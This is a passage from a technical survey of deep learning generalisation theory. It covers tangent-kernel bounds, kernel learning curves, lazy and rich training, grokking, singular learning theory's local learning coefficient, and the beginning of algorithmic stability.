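yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the squared lengths of y's components along the eigenvectors of H, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. With 100 examples and labels of +1 and −1, the squared length of y is 100. If y lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 20, then yᵀH⁻¹y = 5 and the bound is √(10/100), or about 0.3. If the eigenvalue is 0.1, then yᵀH⁻¹y = 1,000 and the bound is √20, or about 4.5.

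Random labels have, on average, equal components along every eigenvector. Each diagonal entry of H is ½, so the eigenvalues average ½ and their reciprocals average at least 2. The average of yᵀH⁻¹y is therefore at least 2n, which corresponds to a bound of 2 for any number of examples. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. As they replaced more labels with random ones, the bound rose roughly in step with the test error.

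The same eigenvalues explain why random labels take longer to fit, as Zhang and colleagues observed in 2016. Each training step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 21 steps when λ is 20 and about 4,600 when λ is 0.1.

The proof shows that gradient descent moves the weights a total distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), and that the Rademacher complexity of all networks within a distance B of the starting point is about B/√(2n). So this is still uniform convergence, over a ball whose radius depends on the labels. The bound passes the randomisation test, and unlike the margin and PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017, it can be computed from the data without training a network. But it relies on the kernel staying fixed. The theorem on training speed requires a width that grows as n⁷, which is 10¹⁴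 for 100 examples even before the other factors. Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu proved a similar bound for deep networks. In the form given in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), their bound is larger by a factor of the depth.

### Predicting the learning curve

Kernel regression is simple enough that theorists can calculate its expected test error instead of bounding it. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) does this from the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ, taken over the whole distribution of inputs. In an equivalent form from later work, one first finds the number κ for which

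Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) = n

Regression on n examples then recovers, on average, a share sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the target's component along eigenfunction i. If that component has size cᵢ and the labels contain noise with variance σ², the expected squared error on new noisy labels is approximately

(Σ (1 − sᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ²) / (1 − Σ sᵢ²/n)

Suppose a kernel has 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001, and there are 100 examples without noise. Then κ is about 0.109, and regression recovers 90% of a strong component (eigenvalue 1) but only 0.9% of a weak one (eigenvalue 0.001). If the target is a strong component, the error is about 1% of the target's variance. If it is a weak one, the error is about 108%, slightly worse than always predicting zero. For 1,000 equal eigenvalues, the formula gives an added error from noise of 0.11σ², which matches the figure for 1,000 features in the double descent table.

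Applying these formulas to real data long required computing the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions numerically. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replaced this computation with an approximation that uses the covariance matrix of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the target. They proved the approximation for Gaussian inputs and found that it also predicts learning curves well on CIFAR-5m, Street View House Numbers and ImageNet. Few theories predict the test error of a learning method from statistics of real images, but this one does so only for kernel regression. The result for ordinary networks is weaker, namely that fully connected networks whose features changed during training still learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

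Architecture can matter even when the features are fixed. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, analysed infinitely wide convolutional networks, whose kernels compare small patches of the input. If the target depends only on small patches, these kernels can learn it without the enormous amount of data that high-dimensional inputs normally require.

### Lazy and rich training

A fixed kernel leaves out feature learning, which is change in how the hidden layers represent an input. Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, show how much the representations of an ordinary network move. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and joined its early layers from one point in training to its later layers from another. Later layers from epoch 300 (the 300th pass over the data) still classified more than 98% of the training images correctly when joined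 to early layers from epoch 150. But later layers from epoch 1,000 did steadily worse when joined to early layers from further back in training. Ruan and colleagues prove that this decline cannot happen in a network with a fixed tangent kernel.

Fixed features also reduce accuracy. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and reached about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was a record for a pure kernel method, but it was about six percentage points below the corresponding finite network, even when that network was trained without batch normalisation.

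The scale of the output partly determines whether the features change during training. For example, the network α(wa − 1) outputs 0 when both weights start at 1. To fit a label of 1 exactly, it needs wa = 1 + 1/α. Since the weights stay equal, the tangent kernel, which is α²(w² + a²), grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. It grows by 1% when α = 100 and elevenfold when α = 0.1. A large multiplier lets the network fit the label with tiny changes in the weights, which Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called lazy training. Researchers call the opposite case rich.

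Simon and colleagues reproduce one of Chizat's experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. When the multiplier is 30, the loss falls while the weights hardly move. When it is 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions used in the smaller network.

Very wide networks can be rich too. Suppose the network above, with m hidden units, has a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m. With 10,000 units, moving every unit's weights by 0.01 then changes the output by at most 0.01, so each unit has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1. Around 2018, four groups worked out the limit of this network as m grows. They tracked how the distribution of weights across units changes, instead of following each unit separately. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory.

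These first results covered one hidden layer. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the idea to deep networks with the maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for how starting weights and learning rates should change with width. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. A hidden unit with m inputs has m such weights, and their changes tend to push its value the same way, so the value changes by about ηm. To keep this change the same at every width, η has to shrink as 1/m. For example, a learning rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096.

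This let researchers tune a small network and use the same settings, suitably scaled, for a large one. Yang and colleagues tested the method on transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but under the new rules it stayed nearly constant. Simon and colleagues note that the theory holds in the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the settings already transfer at ordinary widths.

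*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls hyperparameter transfer perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory. The post, by the same writer as the LessWrong retrospectives on Zhang and colleagues and on Nagarajan and Kolter, adds that none of this work addresses the puzzles in those papers. That seems right, because the transfer rules, which keep each update at a useful size, are the same for true and random labels.

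Lazy training may still describe some practical cases. According to Simon and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to their linearised versions during fine-tuning, which starts from features learned in earlier training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the tangent kernel of a finite network as a practical diagnostic, for instance for studying transfer learning and searching for good architectures.

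### Strong components first

To see what feature learning adds, theorists look for models that have it but are still simple enough to solve. The oldest is the deep linear network, a network with several layers and no nonlinear units. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved its training exactly for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitably aligned starting weights. Training then splits into independent components, one for each singular value s of the correlation between inputs and outputs. With two layers, the strength σ of each component obeys the equation from matrix factorisation:

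dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor 2σ is the tangent kernel for that component, and it grows as the network learns. With a single layer the factor is always 1, so every component approaches its target at the same relative speed.

Suppose the true signal has s = 1, noise in the training data has produced a spurious component with s = 0.1, and the learned value of each starts at one millionth. By time 20, the two-layer network has learned the signal almost completely, while its learned value for the noise component is still below 0.0001. A single-layer network has fitted both by then. The two-layer network's advantage here depends on stopping training before it fits the noise, because both networks eventually reach the same solution. With fewer examples than weights, the order of learning can also change which solution training reaches, as it does in matrix sensing.

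### Finding the relevant directions

Single-index models are a second solvable family. The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates, and the label g(u·x) depends on x only through one unknown direction u. Multi-index models allow the label to depend on a few directions.

The tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it cannot exploit this structure. In the bound by Arora and colleagues, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9p²‖β‖^(2p) for labels of the form (β·x)ᵖ, where p is 1 or an even number. With inputs of length one spread evenly over d dimensions, β must have length about √d to give labels of ordinary size, so the bound requires a multiple of dᵖ examples. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that the kernels themselves have this limitation, because with substantially fewer than dᵖ examples they learn essentially nothing of the target's degree-p part.

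A network that moves its weights can find u first. If g has a linear component, the average of y·x over all inputs points along u, and the first gradient step pushes the hidden units in that direction. An average over n examples has a random error of length about √(d/n), so a few multiples of d examples are enough to estimate the direction. After that, the remaining problem is nearly one-dimensional. If g has no linear component, as with g(z) = z² − 1, the step pushes a unit with weights w by an amount proportional to (w·u)u. At a random start w·u is about 1/√d, so the push exceeds the random error only when n is above about d².

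Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi turned this idea into a theorem in 2022. A network with one hidden layer can learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions from about d²r + drᵖ examples, provided that the target's average second derivatives reveal all r directions. For d = 1,000 and r = 2, without constants, the two requirements are:

| Degree of the target | Fixed kernel | Network that learns features |
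|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 2.00 million |
| 3 | 1 billion | 2.01 million |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 2.02 million |

At degree 2 the theorem gives the network no advantage. At higher degrees the advantage is very large, but it comes entirely from the assumption that only two of a thousand directions matter. The proof also assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, which practitioners don't do.

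Some evidence suggests that real networks pick out relevant directions too. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the first layer's weights W₁ with the gradient of the output with respect to the input, ∇ₓf. They found that W₁ᵀW₁ is often nearly proportional to the average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ. For a single-index target this average is a multiple of uuᵀ, so a first layer that follows the rule responds only to the input's component along u. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact but often strikingly accurate, and say that theory only partly explains it.

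### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a network can start to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, which they called grokking. They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, with part of each table held out. In one run trained on half the table, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took close to a million steps to catch up. Training error is essentially zero throughout the delay, so it can't distinguish a network that generalises from one that doesn't.

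Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network learns. They trained a transformer with a single layer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represents each number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for a few frequencies ω, all multiples of 2π/113. It combines these with the standard trigonometric identities and gives each possible answer c a score that is a weighted sum of

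cos(ω(a + b − c))

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the highest-scoring wrong one, whose cosine is 0.998. But that wrong answer differs from one frequency to another, so summing over several frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than any other.

Nanda and colleagues could track the algorithm during training only because they had first worked out what the finished network does. The network memorised the training pairs in roughly the first 1,400 passes over the data. It then built the trigonometric circuit gradually over about 8,000 passes, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised solution. The sudden change in accuracy therefore followed a slow change in the weights.

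Theorists have linked the delay to the move from lazy to rich training. In 2023 Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved that networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay first reach the kernel solution, stay near it for a long time, and then switch sharply to a solution with a small norm or a large margin. The weight decay determines how long the delay lasts. If weights shrink as e^(−λt), those that start 100 times too large take a time of ln(100)/λ to reach ordinary size, which is about 4,600 for λ = 0.001. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found the same sequence in a regression problem without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the only possible cause.

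Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues proved in 2024 that networks in the kernel regime cannot generalise well on modular addition from few examples. If each number is a separate symbol, the starting kernel depends only on which numbers two pairs share, so 3 + 5 counts as equally similar to 3 + 90 and 3 + 6. A model with this symmetry needs a constant fraction of the whole table to reach a low test error. They also proved that networks with a certain kind of unit and a limit on their largest weight can generalise from a much smaller share. In their experiments, these networks and simple transformers left the kernel regime only after they had fitted the training data.

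These results explain grokking as a change in the network's features that is no longer visible in the training loss. They depend on tasks where the initial features are nearly useless, and on settings that keep the network in the lazy regime early in training.

### An evolving kernel

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to keep the kernel equations while letting the kernel change. At each moment, the training and test outputs change only if the weights change, and the weights change only if the training errors produce a gradient. A pattern of errors whose contributions to the gradient cancel therefore changes no output. Suppose the training set contains the same photograph twice, with labels 1.2 and 0.8. The network can learn the average of 1, but the leftover errors of +0.2 and −0.2 pull the weights in exactly opposite directions, so they remain in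 the training error without affecting any test prediction.

Litman and Guo add up the effect of the changing kernel over all of training. The patterns that training reduced form what they call the signal channel, and those it left unchanged form the reservoir. They prove that nothing in the reservoir affects a test prediction, even if the kernel changes a great deal.

They then use the reservoir to explain benign overfitting, arguing that the noise is trapped where it doesn't affect test predictions. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because a network that fits every noisy label exactly has no training error left in any pattern, so all the noise has gone through the signal channel. When benign overfitting occurs in linear regression, the fitted noise does affect new predictions, but its effects mostly cancel out. The reservoir better describes a network that stops training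 before it has fitted the noise.

They offer a separate argument for noise that does enter the signal channel. Under stochastic gradient descent, true patterns push the weights the same way at every step, so their effect grows in proportion to the training time T. The random part of each small batch's gradient changes direction from step to step, so its effect grows only as √T. Noise in the labels of a fixed training set also produces a steady push, which they show is smaller than the true one by a factor of about √n. This last result assumes that replacing two training examples barely changes the gradient along the noisy patterns. Such stability is close to what a theory of generalisation has to prove, and it can't be taken for granted, because networks can memorise random labels.

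Their central theorem states that, for squared error, a single matrix built from the kernels along the training path converts the changes in the training outputs into the changes in the test outputs. In their experiment, the predicted test changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 0.165. The kernel changed a lot during training, and its distance from the starting kernel peaked at 4.8 times the starting kernel's size before settling at 2.4 times.

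For any one run, some matrix must turn the training changes into the test changes, so this matrix is interesting for how it is constructed. Constructing it requires the kernel between every test and training input at each moment of the run. That kernel can be computed only once the network has finished training, when its test predictions are available directly. The bound by Arora and colleagues can be computed before training only because it assumes that the kernel will not change. Nobody yet has an equally general way to calculate in advance how the kernel of a real network will change.

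Litman and Guo also derive a rule that works during training, without the rest of the path. For each step, they ask whether an update based on the other examples in a batch would reduce the loss on the one left out. This leads them to update a weight only if

(average gradient)² > (variance of the gradient) / (b − 1)

where b is the batch size and both quantities are for that weight across the batch. With 33 examples, the average has to exceed about 0.18 standard deviations. The calculation gives an unbiased estimate of progress on new data if each batch is fresh. Repeated passes over the same examples break this condition, and Litman and Guo add corrections for that case.

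They tested the rule on division modulo 97, using a quarter of the table for training. A small transformer reached 95% accuracy on held-out pairs after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard version of Adam with weight decay. This comparison kept all other settings fixed, although the length of the grokking delay is sensitive to settings such as weight decay. They also fine-tuned a small language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between pairs of answers, after swapping 30% of the preferences. Its final accuracy at ranking answers was 0.641 with their rule and 0.566 without it. Finally, they trained a network to solve a differential equation from noisy starting data. AdamW needed 2.4 times as many steps as their rule on this task, after they had tuned its learning rate.

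## Degenerate minima and the local learning coefficient, 2009 to 2026

The weights of an overparameterised network can usually change in many directions without changing its output. A parameter count still includes these directions. The second derivative of the loss is zero in a direction where the loss never changes, but it can also be zero in one where the loss rises slowly at first and steeply later.

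Sumio Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, set out singular learning theory, which offers a more careful count. A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different functions and a technical condition guarantees that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters. Models that fail either requirement, including neural networks, are singular.

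### Volume instead of curvature

In a model with one weight w and the loss w², the loss is below 0.0001 when w lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of width 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and has width 0.2. Lowering the limit on the loss by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first width a hundredfold, to 0.0002, and the second only tenfold, to 0.02. The widths are proportional to ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), where ε is the allowed loss, and these exponents are the learning coefficients of the two minima.

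For a network with weights w\*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose expected loss on new data is within ε of the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 1 in the examples here, and c is a constant. The definition requires w\* to be a local minimum of the expected loss.

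When the loss is a sum of terms that depend on different parameters, the learning coefficients of those terms add up. A quadratic term contributes 1/2, a quartic term contributes 1/4, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. A regular model with d parameters has d quadratic directions, so its learning coefficient is d/2. As functions of three parameters, w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ and w₁² have the same Hessian at the minimum, but their learning coefficients are 1 and 1/2.

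In the two-weight network with loss (wa − 1)²/2, the weights with loss below ε form a strip around the curve wa = 1, whose width is proportional to √ε. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 everywhere on the curve, even though the sharpness varies. More generally, Lau, Furman and colleagues prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Such a change can multiply small volumes only by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent. The objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness therefore does not apply to λ.

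Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as a number of bits. Once ε is small, halving it requires about λ more bits to specify the weights. This resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 argument, and it suggests that networks with small coefficients should be easier to compress. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the loss may rise by 0.0001, 100 possible values (6.6 bits) are enough to store the weight when the loss is w², and ten (3.3 bits) are enough when it is w⁴. But λ gives only the rate at which the number of bits grows as ε shrinks. A loss of 1,000,000w² has the same coefficient as w², 1/2, but needs ten more bits at every precision, so anyone compressing a network to a fixed precision still has to consider curvature.

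### Free energy and Bayesian prediction

Watanabe's main theorems concern Bayesian learning, which does not pick a single network. It starts with a prior density φ(w) over the weights, multiplies it by the probability that each network assigns to the training labels, and averages the networks' predictions using the result, the posterior. Let Lₙ(w) be the average over n training examples of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The free energy of a neighbourhood W of w\* is

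F = −ln ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral runs over W. The lower the free energy, the more posterior probability the neighbourhood has. Watanabe's formula, in its local form, is

F ≈ n Lₙ(w\*) + λ ln n

apart from a term in ln ln n and others that do not grow with n. The first term is the total training loss at w\*. The second comes from volume. Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the integral, their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n. For a regular model the second term is (d/2) ln n.

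Suppose one neighbourhood has a coefficient of 10 and another has a coefficient of 50 but an average loss that is lower by 0.01. The second neighbourhood has an advantage of 0.01n in the first term and a disadvantage of 40 ln n in the second term. The posterior concentrates on the simpler solution until there are about 43,000 examples, then moves to the more accurate one. If the losses are equal, the posterior favours the solution with the smaller coefficient, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the local coefficient to grokking, where a memorising solution and a generalising one both fit the training data.

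Watanabe also proved that the expected test loss of the averaged Bayesian prediction exceeds the lowest loss the model can achieve by about

λ/n

when n is large. The free-energy formula shows where this comes from. Adding one example raises the free energy of the whole model, on average, by exactly the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction on that example. As n becomes n + 1, λ ln n grows by about λ/n.

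For a regular model the excess is d/(2n). With ResNet-110's 1.7 million parameters and 50,000 examples, that would be 17, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. A coefficient λ of 5,000 would reduce the excess to 0.1. So a Bayesian learner with many parameters need not generalise badly if λ is far below d/2.

### Sampling around one network

Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. Miki Aoyagi did so for deep linear networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound in three-layer networks with sufficiently smooth units. A singular model doesn't always have a smaller λ at its singular points. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) studied networks with polynomial units at points where one would expect λ to drop, and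 found that it equals half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetries.

For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained weights w\* and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They draw weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

Here β = 1/ln n makes the distribution broader than the ordinary posterior, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w\*. The estimate is

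nβ × (average Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w\*))

Without the pull, the estimate is exactly 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of about 46. Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step of small-batch gradient descent. Each sample takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step.

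They tested the estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true value. The estimates were accurate, even at weights found by training rather than at the exact optimum.

Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of the local learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. The training loss was close to zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished between them. Sharpness once had the same kind of evidence in its favour, but its link with test error later proved to depend on the training settings and the type of network. The true coefficients of ResNet18 are also unknown, so Lau and colleagues interpret only the differences between similar runs.

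If the sampler's steps are too small, it doesn't move far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it infinite. If γ is too small, the sampler can escape to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative, although λ itself can't be. If γ is too large, the pull towards w\* outweighs the effect of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend checking that the sampled loss has levelled off, and they removed a few failed runs from the ResNet18 results by hand.

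*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that such checks are hard to interpret when the true value is unknown. Its algorithm computes the coefficient exactly for any polynomial loss with two parameters, but such losses are far simpler than a network's. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the limit of vanishing loss by estimating the volume itself at a fixed cutoff. This needs fewer samples and allows comparisons between unrelated networks, but rescaling the weights changes the volume.

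### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout training. They first studied a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, which learned to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. They marked a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model between boundaries.

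| Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses positions and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads begin to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | None |

An attention head is part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier in a text, they raise the probability of "ley" after the next "Durs". The loss curve does not clearly show these boundaries. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500 the estimated local learning coefficient fell, so by this measure the model became simpler.

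The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Each input sequence contained examples of a different linear function, which the model had to infer in order to predict the next value. By step 1,000 it had learned to predict values near zero whatever the examples were, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Both of these stage boundaries are visible in the loss. From step 40,000 to step 320,000 the estimated coefficient dropped in two stages. Predictions for typical sequences kept improving, but those for unusually large inputs got worse. Many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero over the same period. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop, because the output no longer depended on many other weights. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one of the four stage boundaries in this model.

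Five training runs of each model gave similar stages. The exact boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as level. Hoogland and colleagues use the word "drives" in their title but leave establishing a causal link to future work. They also call the falling coefficient an open problem, since the theory's usual examples describe moves to lower loss and higher complexity. They cannot explain why the estimator gives stable values during training, when the weights are generally not at a minimum and λ is not defined.

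### One attention head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same small language model, which has eight heads in each layer. They estimated a coefficient for each head while holding all other weights fixed. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training, then separated. A standard clustering method grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched what the heads did, as judged by separate tests. In the second layer, the heads with high coefficients had memorised many common token sequences, while those with low coefficients followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

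Wang and colleagues then measured the loss on computer code instead of general text. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Disabling each head supported the prediction: the head with the higher coefficient mattered more for punctuation and other structural patterns. In this case the coefficient gave information about one part of the network that the overall loss could not.

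At the end of training, however, ranking the heads by their coefficients gives nearly the same order as a method that takes less compute. That method replaces each head's output with its output on a different text and measures the rise in loss. Three more training runs produced similar groups of heads, but some runs had no stage in which the whole model's coefficient fell.

The estimates also differ from the mathematical λ in a way that matters for theory. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200. For a quadratic loss with second derivative h, a direct calculation then gives

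½ × h / (h + 6.7)

where the true coefficient is 1/2 for any positive h. A direction with h = 0.1 adds only 0.007. At these settings the estimate depends heavily on curvature and is closer to an effective dimension, like the one Kharel and colleagues compute from the Hessian, than to a limiting exponent. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values for transformers but have reason to trust their order.

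### A bound for trained networks

None of these experiments proves anything about test error. In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, derived a bound that does not assume Bayesian learning. Let w₀ be a set of weights with the lowest possible expected loss. With high probability, all weights w within some distance δ of w₀ satisfy

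test loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λKB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here λ is the coefficient at w₀, B is the largest possible loss near w₀, K and C are constants that describe how the loss varies there, and η is a margin that can shrink as n grows. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the best possible predictor and that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, which excludes ReLU units.

The proof first shows that the rank of the Hessian, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is at most 2λ. A change of variables splits the loss into one squared term for each nonzero eigenvalue and a remainder that is never negative. The squared terms alone have a learning coefficient of half the rank. Adding the remainder cannot increase the volume of low-loss weights, so λ is at least half the rank. Wang and colleagues had sketched this argument in a footnote. Muta and Imaizumi then count how many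 functions it takes to approximate every network near w₀. This count grows roughly as (1/ε)^r, where ε is the allowed error and r is the rank. A standard uniform convergence argument turns the count into a generalisation bound.

The derivation replaces the rank with 2λ only at the end. The rank is never larger than 2λ, so keeping it would give a bound at least as good. Including the quartic and higher terms, which λ measures and the Hessian does not, therefore cannot tighten this bound. The bound also applies only if training ends within δ of w₀, and the term Cδ² does not shrink with more data.

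One of their examples is a linear network with 23 weights in three layers. It has five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output, and the correct output is always zero. Setting any one layer to zero, with full-rank weights in the other two, gives the right answer. The resulting coefficients are

| Layer set to zero | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| Last | 1 |
| Middle | 1.5 |
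| First | 2.5 |

All three are far below 11.5, the value for a regular model with 23 parameters. Even so, with K and B equal to 1, the square-root term for the first network falls below 1 only when there are more than 18,000 examples.

The three networks compute the same function and have the same test error. Smooth changes of variables do not change the local learning coefficient, but it can differ between separate weight settings that give the same function. This is not a problem in Bayesian learning, where the posterior concentrates around the settings with the smallest coefficient, but gradient descent ends at only one setting, whose coefficient may be larger.

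Muta and Imaizumi also tested the link to the Hessian on small networks whose true coefficients are unknown. With smooth GELU units, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimated coefficient. The results for ReLU units did not clearly support this bound.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorem about test loss therefore covers Bayesian learning, which practitioners rarely use for large networks. Lau and colleagues expect the coefficient to be useful beyond Bayesian learning but say it is unknown whether it will still be connected with generalisation there. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), Furman and Lau call Bayesian learning the best understood method for singular models. Some evidence suggests that Bayesian learning and gradient descent are related. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that small autoencoders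 switch abruptly between ways of encoding their inputs under both, and that the estimated coefficient changes at the same time. The comparison of trained and randomly sampled networks by Mingard and colleagues also suggests a relationship, but neither result shows that gradient descent is generally biased towards small coefficients.

The formulas also describe the limit as n grows with the network fixed. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², the quadratic term is larger when w is very close to zero, so the coefficient is 1/2. But when the allowed loss is well above 0.00000001, the volume behaves as if the coefficient were 1/4, which is the range that matters until there are about 100 million examples.

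Another difficulty is that the free-energy formula leaves out a constant, which includes the number of bits needed to specify the neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood spans a tenth of the prior's range in each of 1.7 million directions, specifying it takes 5.6 million bits. The constant becomes negligible as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity, but not when n is 50,000. And if n grows while the network stays fixed, the network eventually becomes unable to fit random labels, so the classical bounds work too. The puzzle that Zhang and colleagues posed in 2016 is about networks that can fit random labels.

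Joar Skalse raised a different objection in 2023, which Lau and colleagues answer in an appendix. A preference for small coefficients means a preference for functions that are easy for this particular model to represent, and calling those functions simple does not explain why they generalise. Lau and colleagues accept this and give their own example, a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

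Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the squared error relative to f₂ grows as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16, while the identity has a coefficient of 1/2. If the two functions differ by 1 in mean squared error, 56% of values of w give a function within 0.0001 of the lookup table, and only 0.13% give one that close to the identity. A learner biased towards small coefficients would therefore be biased towards the lookup table.

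Lau and colleagues reply that the example is contrived. They suggest, as a direction for research, that λ might measure something close to simplicity in the ordinary sense, because the weights of a real network define an algorithm, much as source code does, rather than just moving between two ready-made functions. Random weights favoured simple functions in the small network with seven binary inputs, but no one has used singular learning theory to derive that preference from the architecture.

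Supporters have sometimes made stronger claims for singular learning theory. Hoogland (2023) argued in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* that capacity measures for whole classes were the wrong tool and that singular learning theory was the most likely route to a theory of deep learning. One commenter replied that such a theory should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory did this less well than the tangent kernel. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet given enough evidence. The later finding about the induction head that specialised in code is the kind of prediction the commenter wanted, although it concerns what part of a network does rather than how well the network performs on new data.

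## How training on one example changes another, 2002 to 2026

Theorists can also study the generalisation gap one training example at a time. A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones because it has seen them, so the gap depends on how much training on an example lowers the model's loss on that example.

In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff built a theory of algorithmic stability on this idea. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, give a short version of the argument. Train one model on a dataset S, and another on a copy of S with one example z replaced by a fresh example z′. Since z and z′ come from the same distribution, the loss of the first model on z has the same expected value as the loss of the second model on z′. On average, therefore,

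test loss − training loss = (loss on z′ without training on it) − (loss on z′ after training on it)

Bousquet and Elisseeff called a learning algorithm uniformly stable if replacing one training example never changes its expected loss at any point by more than ε. The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most ε.

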